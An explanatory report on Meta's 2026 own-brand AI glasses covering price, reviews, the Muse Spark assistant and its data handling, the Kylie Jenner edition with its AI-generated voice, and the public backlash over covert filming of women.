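Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told reporters that the company still worked with EssilorLuxottica on manufacturing, lenses and distribution. MacRumors reported that Meta designed the frames in-house, while Slashdot described EssilorLuxottica as also a design partner. EssilorLuxottica's name is on the arms beside Meta's, in ink that The Shortcut's *Meta Glasses get more affordable with new frames starting at $299* calls "barely visible".

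Bosworth said Meta left the famous brand off to offer more choice and to reach people at a lower price. He called the Ray-Ban Wayfarer "iconic" and said "you pay a premium for that". Gizmodo's reporter found the explanation a bit muddled, but the part about price is clear. EssilorLuxottica described the line similarly in June, when it announced that the two companies were extending access to wearables.

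Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, told The Verge that the company had considered using one of EssilorLuxottica's cheaper brands instead, but that those brands weren't as well known, The Shortcut reported. A little-known brand would have lowered the price without helping to sell the glasses. Meta's own name was at least famous, and after five years and millions of pairs, many people already associated it with the product. Tom's Guide's reporter thought Meta no longer needed another company's logo, though she expected people to keep saying "the Meta Ray-Bans" out of habit.

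The glasses cost $80 less without the Ray-Ban name. The Next Web attributed the lower price to the absence of a "licensing premium", but Meta's saving is harder to know because EssilorLuxottica both owns Ray-Ban and manufactures the new line, and the terms between the companies are private. Some of the $80 could come from a plainer finish or a smaller profit on each pair. The autumn prices suggest that Meta and EssilorLuxottica wanted two distinct tiers. By October, a new Ray-Ban Meta started at $449 and an Adventurer at $249, so the gap between the newest Ray-Ban and the cheapest own-brand model had grown to $200.

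Gizmodo's reporter called dropping the Ray-Ban name possibly Meta's biggest risk yet with its glasses, arguing that the brand had partly shielded them from Meta's poor reputation on privacy. The timing made the risk worse, since WIRED had reported on the face-recognition code in Meta's app less than three weeks earlier. On the new frames, Meta's infinity logo replaced the Ray-Ban name on the lens and the arm. The change makes little practical difference to bystanders because the camera is the same, but anyone who spots the logo can tell that Meta is behind the glasses.

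Tom's Guide's reporter had nearly the opposite worry, that the frames looked so ordinary Meta might lose the free publicity it got when strangers asked wearers about their camera glasses. Strangers who don't ask are also less likely to learn that the glasses can film.

### What the reviewers found

Engadget gave the glasses 8 out of 10 in its full review in July. The reviewer wore a Fury, which weighs 60 grams and is noticeably heavier than the Ray-Ban Optics frames she had tested shortly before. The adjustable nose pads helped keep it firmly in place, but it was not especially comfortable. A ridge along each arm pressed on the side of her head after a few hours, and the weight left deep dents in the sides of her nose.

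Much of this may apply only to the Fury. Currys lists the Adventurer at 53.8 grams, about a tenth lighter than the Fury, and Gizmodo's reporter described its arms as thinner. Engadget's other reporter, who mostly wore the Jenner frame at the launch event, found all three models comfortable for hours at a time. But an afternoon at a company event is a much easier test than several days of ordinary use, so the evidence on comfort is more reliable for the Fury than for the other two.

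The July reviewer found the glasses a little chunkier and less polished than equivalent Ray-Bans. She thought the folding case was less elegant than the classic Ray-Ban case but preferred it because it fits more easily into a small bag. She treated the camera as unchanged from other recent models and did not test its picture quality separately.

The battery lasted her about four and a half hours when she listened to music fairly consistently. That is just over half of the advertised eight hours, but close to the five that Meta's legal notes give for continuous audio. At the launch event, a Jenner pair had dropped from 96 to about 66 percent in roughly an hour. At that rate, a full battery would last a little over three hours, but Engadget's reporter advised against reading much into the drop because the glasses were a demonstration unit in heavy use.

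The July reviewer still considered the Adventurer and Fury great value, and thought that for most people, saving at least $80 would be worth losing some polish. She recommended the more expensive Ray-Ban Optics range instead for people who need prescription lenses, and the Oakley models for those who want sunglasses for sport. Sutrich also recommended the new glasses, but cautioned that they might not suit everyone.

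## Muse Spark in the glasses: what it does and where the data goes

Meta replaced the AI model behind the assistant with Muse Spark in spring 2026, but the camera in the June 2026 glasses was much the same as before. Muse Spark receives the wearer's questions along with any pictures the glasses take to answer them. Wearers can easily miss that those pictures come under different rules from the photos and videos they take for themselves.

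### The model and its July update

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that it was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit Meta had created the year before and spent billions of dollars to staff and equip.

*Life After Llama*, an article about the release, describes Muse Spark as a natively multimodal model (built from the start to handle images as well as text) that does reasoning (working through intermediate steps before it answers). It can also use outside tools and coordinate several AI agents on one task. It led some standard benchmark tests on health and on mixed text and images, but did worse at coding and at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision.

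That mix suits glasses fairly well, since a wearer is more likely to ask about a meal or a street sign than about a computer program. But benchmarks are a weak guide to how well the assistant works in the glasses. Photos may be dark, tilted or half blocked by a hand, and accuracy scores don't measure how long the wearer waits for an answer. In its launch post, Meta promised "smarter answers" and a better understanding of what the wearer sees, but gave no error rate or response time.

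Fortune (2026) recalled accusations that Meta had manipulated test results for an earlier model, which a former Meta AI executive denied. Anyone could download Meta's older Llama models and test them independently, but Muse Spark is closed, so outside testers depend on the access Meta gives them.

Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, in July. Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg said the company was concentrating on strong models "at very low cost", and that the update still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding measure. Low cost matters for a product whose owners may ask dozens of small questions a day. It is unclear whether the glasses now use version 1.1 or a later model.

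### What the assistant does

The new glasses ran Muse Spark from launch. At that point, Meta offered it on the older Ray-Ban and Oakley models only in the United States and Canada. A buyer in Germany could therefore get the newer assistant on Meta's own-brand glasses but not yet on Ray-Bans.

The assistant answers questions about what the camera sees and everyday questions on topics such as sports scores or nearby restaurants. It also helps with a calendar.

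Live translation lets the wearer talk with someone who speaks another language. In June, Meta added 14 languages to the existing six (English, Spanish, French, Italian, German and Portuguese). The additions include Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Russian and Turkish. Danish and Norwegian are missing, although Meta sells the glasses in Denmark and Norway. Meta processes the 14 new languages on remote servers, so the other person's speech has to leave the wearer's phone to be translated.

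Turn-by-turn walking directions were not ready on launch day, but Meta said they were "coming soon" to its glasses without a display. Dynamic photo was due within the month.

The assistant can also log what the wearer eats, though the launch post mentioned only help with "building healthy habits". Muse Spark's strength on health tests is relevant, but judging how much oil is in a dish is harder than recognising the dish. Months of logged meals can also reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a religion.

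Meta releases new features in different countries at different times. Its *AI glasses release notes* list the places where a feature is rolling out gradually. One list includes 21 countries but not Switzerland, where Meta sells the new glasses. The notes also describe small features that have little to do with Muse Spark, such as muting a call by voice or sharing a quick photo to Instagram by saying "Hey Meta, Share an Instant". Viewers see that photo only briefly, but the wearer's Instagram archive keeps it for up to a year.

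### The same kitchen, recorded twice

Suppose a wearer is visiting a friend, who is cooking while a bank letter lies open on the counter. The wearer could press the capture button and film the scene, or say, "Hey Meta, what is she cooking?" Either way, both the friend and the letter are in the camera's view.

The table shows what happens to each recording in the United States. It draws on Meta's help pages and voice notice, and on The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), which describes Meta's help page about pictures taken for the assistant.

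| | Video for the gallery | Question to Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the glasses capture | A video with sound | A photo for the assistant, and a recording of the question |
| Where it ends up | The phone's photo app | Meta's servers |
| How long Meta keeps it | Not at all, or 30 days if cloud media is on | Photo: no stated limit. Voice: up to a year |
| May Meta use it to train AI? | No, according to Meta | Yes, unless the wearer opts out for photos |
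| May a person review it? | No, according to Meta | Yes, unless the wearer opts out for photos |
| Setting that changes this | "Cloud media" | "Store visual data from AI experiences" for photos; for voice, only deletion |

### The video for the gallery

The glasses first store the video in their own memory. When the wearer imports it, the Meta AI app caches a copy and deletes that copy soon afterwards, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. The video then moves to the phone's photo app and is removed from the glasses. The gallery in the Meta AI app only displays what is stored on the phone, so deleting the video there also deletes it from the phone.

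At this point, Meta has a copy only if the wearer has turned on a setting called cloud media. With it on, the app sends photos and videos to Meta's servers, which delete them after 30 days. Some features, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice, need cloud media, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Deleting the video from the gallery also deletes the cloud copy.

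Sources disagree about whether cloud media is on by default. virtual.reality.news cites EFF as saying in March 2026 that it is. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, published that August, calls it optional and describes wearers as opting in. Meta's help page fits Engadget's account better, because it says the app explains the feature and asks for confirmation the first time someone turns it on. Meta may also have changed the default between March and August. Owners can check the setting under "Glasses privacy" in the app's device settings.

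Wearers can also limit what Meta receives by starting a video with the button instead of a spoken command. If they say "Hey Meta, start recording", Meta keeps a recording of the command even if the video never leaves the phone. EFF says that a spoken command also sends the footage to Meta's servers. Meta says in Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of questions and answers for shop staff, that it does not use gallery videos to develop AI, including those started by voice. Both statements could be true, since footage could pass through a server without being used for training.

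Meta also learns a little about the wearer's habits without seeing the video, because it automatically collects Essential Data, which includes when and how often someone uses the glasses, battery condition and error reports. Wearers can choose whether to share Additional Data about how they use the device, but Meta says this choice does not cover photos and videos. Meta's European disclosure (2025) sets no fixed period for keeping data about the glasses' performance and use. The company keeps the data for as long as it needs to and lists advertising among the services the data may help provide or improve.

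### The question to the assistant

When the wearer asks what a friend is cooking, the glasses record the question and take a photo. The phone sends both to Meta's servers, where the assistant works out an answer. The photo may also clearly show other things in the kitchen, such as a bank letter. Engadget noted that the photo does not appear in the gallery, so the wearer may forget that it exists.

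The friend may also get less warning. Biometric Update pointed out that Meta's promise about the capture LED refers to photos and videos "for your gallery", so it may not cover a photo that only the assistant will see. During live AI, the light stays on until the session pauses or ends, according to the answers for Sunglass Hut's staff. Wearers can review and delete their live AI history in the app.

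Until September 2026, anyone who used the camera with the assistant had to let Meta keep the pictures. Contractors reviewed and labelled them to train Meta's AI, as Engadget described in August. Meta then added an opt-out. *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reported the change on 24 September, almost seven months after the Swedish newspapers revealed what workers in Nairobi had seen.

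Wearers can opt out by turning off a switch named "Store visual data from AI experiences". To find it, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026), the wearer takes the glasses out of their case so that they connect, opens the glasses' settings in the Meta AI app, and looks under "Experiences" and then "Meta AI". The News International reported that once the switch is off, Meta no longer stores new pictures, shows them to reviewers or trains on them. The assistant can still look at the pan and answer the question. The only drawback Meta mentions is that visual reminders may work less often.

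This is a real improvement with little downside for the wearer. Turning storage off also benefits bystanders, though they can't make that choice or tell whether the wearer has. But storage is on by default, and turning it off has no effect on pictures that Meta has already processed.

Less obviously, the setting does not cover the AI's written descriptions of a picture, or technical details such as the camera's exposure. Meta might delete the photo of the kitchen but keep a sentence about a woman at a stove with a letter beside her. That sentence is much less revealing than the photo, but if the wearer had asked the assistant to read the letter aloud, the text could contain everything important in the letter.

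### The voice recording

Turning off picture storage doesn't stop Meta from storing the wearer's voice recordings. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores the audio and a written transcript by default for up to one year. Software and trained reviewers use them to improve Meta's products, including its speech recognition. The stored audio includes background sound, so if a friend nearby is on the phone to her doctor when the wearer speaks, part of that call may go to Meta.

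Meta calls accidental recordings "false wakes" and deletes them within 90 days of detecting the mistake. A false wake that the software doesn't detect could stay on Meta's servers for the full year.

Meta changes the pitch of recordings before people review them and gives reviewers access only to what they need for their task. The pitch change makes a familiar voice harder to recognise but doesn't hide a name or an address spoken aloud.

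In an email on 29 April 2025, Meta told owners that it was removing the option to turn off the storage of voice recordings. The email, quoted in MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025), also said that the assistant could always use the camera unless the wearer turned off "Hey Meta". Owners can still delete recordings afterwards, individually or all at once, from the voice activity log in the app. Engadget's reporter warned that people who seldom use the assistant would probably be surprised by how many recordings they found there.

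Turning off "Hey Meta" reduces accidental recordings. The wearer can still call the assistant with the touchpad, as Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* explains, or with the action button on the new glasses. But a question asked either way is still a voice interaction, and Meta stores it.

Meta has a reasonable argument for keeping some recordings. Reviewers can use them to check whether the glasses played the next song when asked, and software trained on only a few accents will misunderstand people with other accents. *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*, a Meta help page for British users, gives speakers of regional dialects as its example. People whom the assistant often misunderstands have the most to gain from this use of recordings.

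That argument is a reason to ask wearers for their recordings, but it doesn't explain why they can't refuse. According to Meta's notice, owners of Ray-Ban Stories can turn off voice storage and still use voice commands, and Meta then deletes each recording as soon as it has processed it. Those glasses, released in 2021, have much simpler commands, so the comparison is imperfect. But if Meta can carry out their commands without keeping the audio, the year-long storage on later models looks more like a choice about training data than a technical need.

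### Different rules in different countries

Meta's treatment of voice recordings outside the United States supports the same conclusion. According to Engadget, wearers in the European Union can opt out of storage because privacy law is stricter there. In India, Meta saves audio only if the wearer opts in. It stores transcripts by default, but the wearer can change that. The Canadian notice describes human review in the same words as the American one.

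| | Storage of voice recordings |
|---|---|
| United States | On, with no way to turn it off; the wearer can delete recordings afterwards |
| European Union | The wearer can opt out |
| India | Off unless the wearer turns it on |

European wearers have more control over their recordings, but Meta no longer excludes their data from its AI training. On 27 May 2026, less than a month before the launch, the company began using interactions with Meta AI in the EU, including questions to the assistant, to improve its AI, according to the answers for Sunglass Hut's staff. Meta says it does not train generative AI on private messages between friends and family.

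The American voice notice, which took effect in July 2025, names the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses but not the line that Meta launched under its own name eleven months later. Meta almost certainly applies the same rules to all of them, since they share an app and an assistant, but it should state this explicitly so that buyers know exactly what they are agreeing to.

### Meta's promise about gallery photos

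Meta's main reply to worried customers is that their own photos and videos are private. A spokesperson told Engadget in August 2026 that "that media stays on the user's device" unless the wearer chooses to share it with Meta or someone else.

Meta's help pages support the promise for videos that the wearer starts with the button and never shares, as long as cloud media is off. UploadVR's coverage of the Swedish investigation likewise said the problem was with pictures taken for the assistant, not with ordinary photos and videos. On this evidence, Meta cannot see everything the glasses record, though many people assume it can.

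One account from Nairobi is harder to reconcile with Meta's promise. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) retells the case of a man who left his glasses recording in a bedroom before his wife came in and undressed. If this was an ordinary video, a reviewer should never have seen it. It could instead have come from a live AI session that the man forgot to end, or from an accidental "Hey Meta", either of which would be consistent with the promise. The published accounts don't establish which explanation is right.

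With cloud media on, the promise is only loosely true. Meta keeps a copy of each photo on its servers for 30 days, so the promise holds only if switching on the setting counts as choosing to share. Meta's description of how it uses photos has also changed. In 2025 a spokesperson said that Meta would not automatically train AI on photos unless the wearer shared them with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). By August 2026, Meta was telling Engadget that it didn't use the content of photos and videos for training or advertising, whether cloud media was on or off. The newer statement is clearer and better for wearers, but outsiders can't verify it because they can't see what happens on Meta's servers.

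The larger difficulty is the word "share". Most people say they share a photo when they post it or send it to someone. Meta also uses the word for asking the assistant a question, and it told Engadget that when people "share content with Meta AI", contractors sometimes review it. A wearer who asks about the saucepan probably thinks of that as using the glasses rather than sharing anything. The assistant's rules also apply to older photos and videos, such as the kitchen video, once the wearer gives them to Meta AI.

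The document for Sunglass Hut tells shop staff to acknowledge a customer's concern honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED", which are Meta's stronger points. It includes an accurate answer for customers who ask directly about contractors. But a customer who asks only whether Meta can see their photos could leave without hearing about the recordings of their voice.

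After the Guardian's investigation of the glasses on 6 August, Gizchina argued that the voice rules were more troubling than the camera, because buyers can see the camera but few will read through the privacy settings before they first say "Hey Meta".

### Wearers who depend on the assistant

Engadget advised people not to use the AI features near documents with personal details. Sighted people can follow that advice by reading a bank letter themselves. But reading letters may be why a blind person owns the glasses, and the alternative may be to show the letter to a relative or a stranger. People who rely on the assistant also send Meta many more pictures than occasional users do.

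The September opt-out helps these wearers most, because they can keep the descriptions and stop Meta from storing new pictures. But the setting doesn't cover the AI's text descriptions or the voice recordings. For an American wearer, those recordings can include every question they ask about their post. Be My Eyes avoids Meta's human reviewers by design, but it does so by connecting a blind person to a volunteer, so the caller at least knows that somebody is looking. The service has more than 9 million volunteers, according to the document for Sunglass Hut.

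## The Kylie Jenner edition and its advertising

The Jenner frame has the same camera and battery as the $299 models, so the extra $100 pays for the design and for Jenner's name and voice. Jenner grew up on her family's reality show, *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, and made her fortune selling lip products through Kylie Cosmetics. She was also the face of Meta's launch advertising.

### What the extra $100 buys

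UploadVR called the slim oval design EssilorLuxottica's smallest frame yet, but it weighs slightly more than the Adventurer, at 54.6 grams according to Meta's *Starfire Kylie Edition* page. Meta designed it to sit low on the nose, so it may seem to be slipping even when worn as intended.

The black version with black lenses and the dark tortoiseshell version with brown lenses each cost $399. A black frame with Transitions lenses costs $479, according to WWD's *Meta Debuts AI Glasses Voiced by Kylie Jenner*. In Germany, Meta charges €419 for the basic version.

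The most visible extra is a small gem in the top right corner of the right lens, near the camera. It catches the light like a camera flash, which Engadget explained as a reference to the paparazzi who follow Jenner. Engadget's reporter noticed it only once while wearing the glasses, when she mistook it for dirt and tried to flick it off. MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out Kylie Jenner-Inspired AI Glasses* describes a gem on each lens, but Meta's page mentions only one. Prescription lenses in this edition come without the gem.

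The metal nose pads are more practical because makeup wipes off them more easily. The idea came up when Meta asked Jenner for advice on the design. Engadget's reporter, who was wearing foundation, found less residue on them than on an Adventurer she tried later. The charging case has a mirror inside, and the glasses play a "sparkling chime" when the wearer puts them on or takes them off, according to Dezeen's *Meta's first in-house AI glasses designs include a Kylie Jenner collaboration*.

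The shape of the Jenner edition may be the best reason to pay more for it. Gizmodo's reporter preferred its size and fit to the other new frames, as did many of the people he watched trying them on. He thought buyers would be surprised by how carefully Meta had designed it. But someone who finds the Adventurer comfortable and doesn't care about Jenner gets very little for the extra $100.

### An assistant that sounds like Jenner

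Owners of the Jenner frame can have Meta AI read out its answers, the set-up instructions and the battery level in Jenner's voice. Meta does not offer the voice on the Adventurer or Fury, although they have the same hardware, so the restriction is commercial rather than technical.

Meta's descriptions of the voice are a little misleading. On its product page, Meta describes the assistant as "voiced by Kylie herself", and Dezeen quoted the company as calling it "powered by Kylie's own voice". But Quartz (2026) called it an AI-generated version of Jenner's voice, and Meta also calls it her "AI voice" further down the product page.

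Jenner recorded some of the glasses' spoken lines. "I recorded all these little lines," she told Elle, as quoted in Hypebae's *Kylie Jenner Drops Meta Glasses With 'Rise and Shine' Greeting*. One is "rise and shine", which she said the glasses play when the wearer puts them on in the morning. The phrase became an internet joke in 2019 after she sang it to her daughter in a video. Engadget's reporter half expected to hear it at the launch event but didn't.

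The voice is probably a mixture of recordings and software imitation. Jenner could record a greeting in advance, but she couldn't record an answer to every possible question, so software has to imitate her for the rest. Meta's launch post didn't mention the voice, and the product page doesn't explain how Meta made it, how much Jenner recorded or whether she has any control over what it can say.

Meta also advertised the voice with the line "You ask. Kylie answers", which Jezebel's *New BFF Alert! Kylie Jenner and Mark Zuckerberg* mocked. The answers come from Muse Spark, a model that failed a few times at the launch event to recognize what Gizmodo's reporter was looking at. On a Jenner pair, the wearer would hear a mistake like that in Jenner's voice.

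Meta had tried celebrity assistants before. In September 2023 it announced virtual assistants for its messaging apps, made with Snoop Dogg, Kylie's sister Kendall Jenner and others (Oreskovic, 2023). These chat characters used the celebrities' faces but had different names, and Meta dropped them within a year. In September 2024 it gave Meta AI the voices of actors including Judi Dench and John Cena at no extra charge. Jenner's voice is available only with a $399 pair of glasses.

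### Whom Meta wanted to reach

Meta (2026) described three frames to suit "different faces, moods, and occasions" and argued in its launch post that people will wear AI glasses every day if they are stylish and useful. EssilorLuxottica presented the whole line as a way to extend access to wearables. In these explanations, neither company named women or Jenner's fans as the intended customers.

The product's design suggests a more specific audience. Makeup-friendly nose pads and a mirrored case make the most sense for people who wear makeup, and the smaller frame suits smaller faces. The Next Web's *Meta’s $399 Kylie Jenner glasses will talk back in her voice* (2026) reasonably inferred that Meta wanted a mass-market beauty audience for a product it had so far sold mostly to early adopters and people who film things.

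Jenner is also unusually easy for Meta to promote. She has 382 million followers on Instagram, which Meta owns, according to Glossy. Before the launch, Mark Zuckerberg presented the glasses to a small group of writers and tastemakers, and the stylist Law Roach and the DJ Peggy Gou attended Meta's party. Meta also held an event in New York for hundreds of online creators a week before the glasses went on sale. Fast Company Middle East's *Influencers are excited about Meta’s glasses* reported that the Jenner deal was winning over female influencers in particular.

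Jenner talked mostly about taste. She told Elle that a few years earlier she would probably have wanted "something bolder", but that these felt like glasses she would "actually reach for every single day". This fits Meta's aim, because the camera and assistant are useful only when the owner is wearing the glasses. Reporters could also easily check whether she wore them every day.

### Other celebrity deals

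Celebrity deals are common in wearable technology. Digital Trends' *Meta launches its own smart glasses* cited footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's deal with the fitness-band maker Whoop, basketball player Stephen Curry's with Google's Fitbit Air, and Kim Kardashian's with the headphone maker Beats. Ronaldo and Curry give fitness trackers some authority because they train for a living. Kardashian, Jenner's half-sister, is the closer comparison because her appeal to headphone buyers is also mainly about style.

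Meta had used celebrities, including a member of Jenner's family, to sell glasses before. *Watch Chris Pratt & Hemsworth Use AI Glasses* (Meta, 2025) announced two Super Bowl advertisements for the Ray-Ban models, featuring the actors Chris Pratt and Chris Hemsworth and Jenner's mother, Kris. They were advertising somebody else's design, whereas Kylie Jenner put her name on the product, which probably made her a more obvious target when people objected to it. The comparison with Beats also fails here because headphones don't film the people around the wearer.

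### The film

The main advertisement follows Jenner through a busy morning, mostly from her point of view. Assistants bring her flowers and dab cream on her hand, a man cleans the pool, and workers ask where to put a large sculpture. She then takes a can of spray paint from her closet, drives to a billboard of her own face and writes "XO Kylie" across it. The music is by the Australian producer Ninajirachi.

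Critics disagree about whether the film shows any of the glasses' functions. Salon's *Kylie Jenner can’t redeem AI glasses* (2026) said it showed none and suggested that this was deliberate. But Weeks, in *Kylie Jenner is laundering Meta’s surveillance state*, described Jenner asking the glasses to translate a fan letter and taking a call from her mother while looking through her clothes. The two critics may have watched different cuts. If Weeks is right, Meta chose two uses that don't involve photographing anyone, although the film's viewpoint still shows the staff roughly as a camera on Jenner's face would.

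404 Media's *I Have Thoughts About That Kylie Jenner Meta Glasses Ad* described the film as creepy and as an attempt to repair a damaged brand. The technology site had spent years documenting the use of the glasses by police officers and harassers. Stereogum's *Ninajirachi Soundtracks Kylie Jenner Meta AI Glasses Campaign* (2026) expressed disappointment at the musician's involvement and claimed that "no one likes smart glasses" except people comfortable with surveillance. That is plainly an exaggeration, since millions of people had bought a pair by then.

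### The case against Jenner

The most serious criticism of Jenner was that she was helping to make camera glasses look harmless to women, even though men had used them to film and harass women. Salon called the partnership an "insultingly transparent attempt at reputation laundering". Chills' *Meta Thinks Kylie Jenner Can Fix Its Glasses Problem* made a similar point. The writer asked nearly all the women they knew about the glasses, and almost all of those living in New York said a man wearing a pair had approached them on the street with an odd question. One writer's friends are a poor sample, but however common this is, a softer frame and a makeup-proof nose pad don't protect women from being filmed.

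Jenner has a partial defence. She did not design the camera or the face-recognition code, and translation and hands-free calls are as useful to women as to men. Salon itself accepted that smart glasses can help people with impaired sight or hearing. Still, she promoted the product soon after WIRED's report on that code, and the gem beside the camera is a decorative reference to her own experience of unwanted photographers. Critics could reasonably expect her to have thought about the people the glasses film.

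Salon also quoted Inae Oh of Mother Jones, who thought Jenner's power to sell things was "far shakier in 2026". This is hard to reconcile with the first criticism, since Jenner can't do much to clean up Meta's reputation if she doesn't influence people. Salon's own examples, her sister Kendall's promotion of the failed Fyre Festival and a ridiculed Pepsi advertisement, were also weak because both dated from 2017 and neither involved Kylie.

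In July, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider wrote that Jenner seldom seemed to wear the glasses in public. Pixel Envy's *Kylie Jenner Is Barely Using Her Own Meta Glasses* quotes Notopoulos's examples. Jenner wore what looked like other sunglasses at the World Cup final and took pictures with an old-fashioned compact camera at a Knicks basketball game. The second example is doubtful because the game was probably played before the glasses went on sale. Jezebel was already writing about the aftermath of the Knicks' victory two days after the launch. Jenner did wear the glasses in an Instagram post for her swimwear. A few public appearances can't show what she wears at home, but they don't support her remark about reaching for the glasses every day.

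Fashion coverage was friendlier. Royce, in *Kylie Jenner’s New Meta Sunglasses Combine ‘90s Style & Artificial Intelligence*, praised the nostalgic shape and compared it with Jenner's own sunglasses. Engadget's reporter left the launch "slightly obsessed" with the frame. These writers mostly judged the glasses' appearance, so their praise doesn't contradict objections to the camera.

### The posters in London

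In mid-July, a British activist group called Everyone Hates Elon, known for mock Tesla advertisements, put up parodies of the Jenner campaign at London bus stops. Nayyar (2026) reported on them in *Guerrilla London Bus Ads Mock Kylie Jenner’s Meta Glasses Campaign*, published on 15 July in the art magazine Hyperallergic. From the front, the best-known poster looked like an ordinary picture of Jenner in the glasses, but from the side her face became a skull-like alien with a message about always watching.

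The group used a lenticular print, in which thin strips of two pictures alternate beneath a sheet of narrow ridges. The ridges act as lenses, so a person in front sees one picture and a person at the side sees the other. Creative Bloq's *The Kylie Jenner optical illusion 'advert' says what everyone's really thinking* explains that the design refers to John Carpenter's 1988 film *They Live*, whose hero finds sunglasses that reveal hidden commands in advertisements and aliens disguised as people.

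Meta had not authorised the poster, but reports differ on whether the group altered one of Meta's own or made a new one. International Business Times UK's *London Bus Stop Poster Brutally Mocks Kylie Jenner and Meta's AI Glasses* (2026) described an altered advertisement, and Creative Bloq thought the group had added an overlay to an existing billboard. Bell (2026), in *Activist group takes over London bus stops with fake Meta Glasses ads*, called the posters fakes. Fstoppers' *This Kylie Jenner Ad Hides a Disturbing Secret* described a spoof that the group had installed near Meta's London headquarters. A new print seems more likely, because the illusion needs both pictures in the same set of strips.

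The group told Hyperallergic that Meta, after years of tracking people online, "wants to track us in the real world too". The slogan "always watching" exaggerated what the glasses on sale did, since their camera wasn't on all the time, though Fstoppers argued that the stunt didn't need to exaggerate. The slogan better describes a mode that Meta was reportedly testing, which would take a picture every few seconds.

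The group's next poster showed the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, instead of Jenner, wearing Meta's glasses. *Jeffrey Epstein Dons Meta AI Glasses in Damning Guerrilla Ad* (Nayyar, 2026) reported that it went up outside Ray-Ban's main London shop over the weekend of 8 August. The caption recommended the glasses for "people who don't do consent". In September, stickers against "pervert glasses" appeared on the London Underground, according to Huck's *Activists slam “pervert glasses” in new guerrilla campaign*. By then the protest was about covert filming in general, and the choice of shop had extended it to Ray-Ban.

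### Sales and opinion

No published sales figure separates the Jenner frame from Meta's other glasses. Even strong sales would be hard to attribute to Jenner, because Meta introduced her edition, a lower starting price and a new brand on the same day, which was also the first day of Prime Day. Meta would have to show, for instance, that her frame brought in customers who would not have bought an Adventurer.

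Meta still listed the Jenner frame at $399 after introducing the $249 Adventurer in October, so it had not permanently cut the price by then. That could mean the frame was selling well enough, or that Meta wanted to keep an expensive model in the range.

There is also little evidence about public opinion. Jezebel found both admiration and anger under Jenner's Instagram posts but did not count the comments. It also guessed, without offering evidence, that a flattering People article about her relationship with the actor Timothée Chalamet was damage control. The influencers who liked the glasses had come to Meta's marketing event, and many of them earn money by promoting products.

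There is also no good evidence that the campaign caused the hostility that followed. In December 2025, six months before the launch, a content creator posted a video of a young woman smashing his Ray-Ban Metas on the subway, and social media users cheered her. The posters' effect is just as uncertain. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* mentions them alongside new action by Meta, but that action dealt with harassment videos and the glasses' safeguards, not the advertising.

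## The summer backlash against the glasses, July and August 2026

By the time the parody posters went up in London, many people online were calling Meta's product "pervert glasses". The nickname is older than the $299 line. The New York Post used it in April 2026 in a story about strangers who used Ray-Ban Metas to film women and put the footage online. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted the story.

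The backlash spread much further around the start of July. Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* described regular posts on the social network Bluesky suggesting that somebody punch wearers in the face. "Meta Glasses" also trended repeatedly on Threads, Meta's own network, mostly because of complaints. Social Media Today reported that the singer Lorde told a festival crowd in Madrid, "Don't get the glasses," and added, "Not sexy."

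### Why the reaction grew after the launch

Engadget linked the stronger reaction to the cheaper line and to the reports about face recognition. Both came in June, so the timing fits either explanation. Price alone is a weak explanation, because Meta had already sold camera glasses for $299. But the launch put Meta's own name on the frames and came with a large celebrity campaign, so many people who had ignored the Ray-Bans probably first heard about camera glasses that summer.

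More people were also wearing smart glasses. *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that worldwide shipments of smart glasses without a display had risen 167 percent in a year, to about 2.25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Meta launched its cheaper line after that quarter.

Fortune has explained the nickname in two ways. Sataua traced it to prank videos and to pick-up artists, men who film themselves approaching women and post the videos as entertainment or dating advice. A later article connected it with footage of people undressing, which recalls the workers in Nairobi. The Post's April story covered both complaints, and the nickname fits either one. Thorin Klosowski of EFF told Sataua that people had at first worried about what Meta did with data and were now equally worried about what wearers did in public.

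### Covert filming of women

On 21 August, CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* reported on a woman who found out that a man wearing the glasses had secretly filmed her. Friends and people she had not talked to in years sent her the video. She said it had spread "across all platforms" and had "probably over 200,000 views".

This appears to be a case that CNN covered in February and Greene (2026) retold for People in *Woman Sees Video Online of Man Asking for Her Number*. A man started a conversation with a woman in an airport lounge in Washington, D.C., and she gave him her number. At home she looked him up and found a TikTok account full of videos of him approaching women at airports. He then texted her the footage of their conversation and tried to persuade her to let him post it. She refused, and he posted it anyway. Later, a stranger in a busy market showed her the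 video and asked whether it was her.

She could do little about it, and refusing permission had made no difference. The man eventually took the video down, according to the CNN report transcribed in GoTranscript's *Smart Glasses Spark Concern Over Covert Public Filming (Full Transcript)*, but deleting one post doesn't remove copies other people have saved or shared. According to the same report, Americans may generally film in places where nobody can reasonably expect privacy.

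Someone who doesn't know they are being filmed could still have a privacy claim, according to Gene Kang, a lawyer quoted in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026). Kang said that a person who sees a phone pointed at them and doesn't object might have consented by implication, but this is much harder to argue when the person doesn't know there is a camera. He was less hopeful about a popular theory that singing a Disney song would get a video removed for copyright infringement, because the singer doesn't own the song and so can't enforce the copyright.

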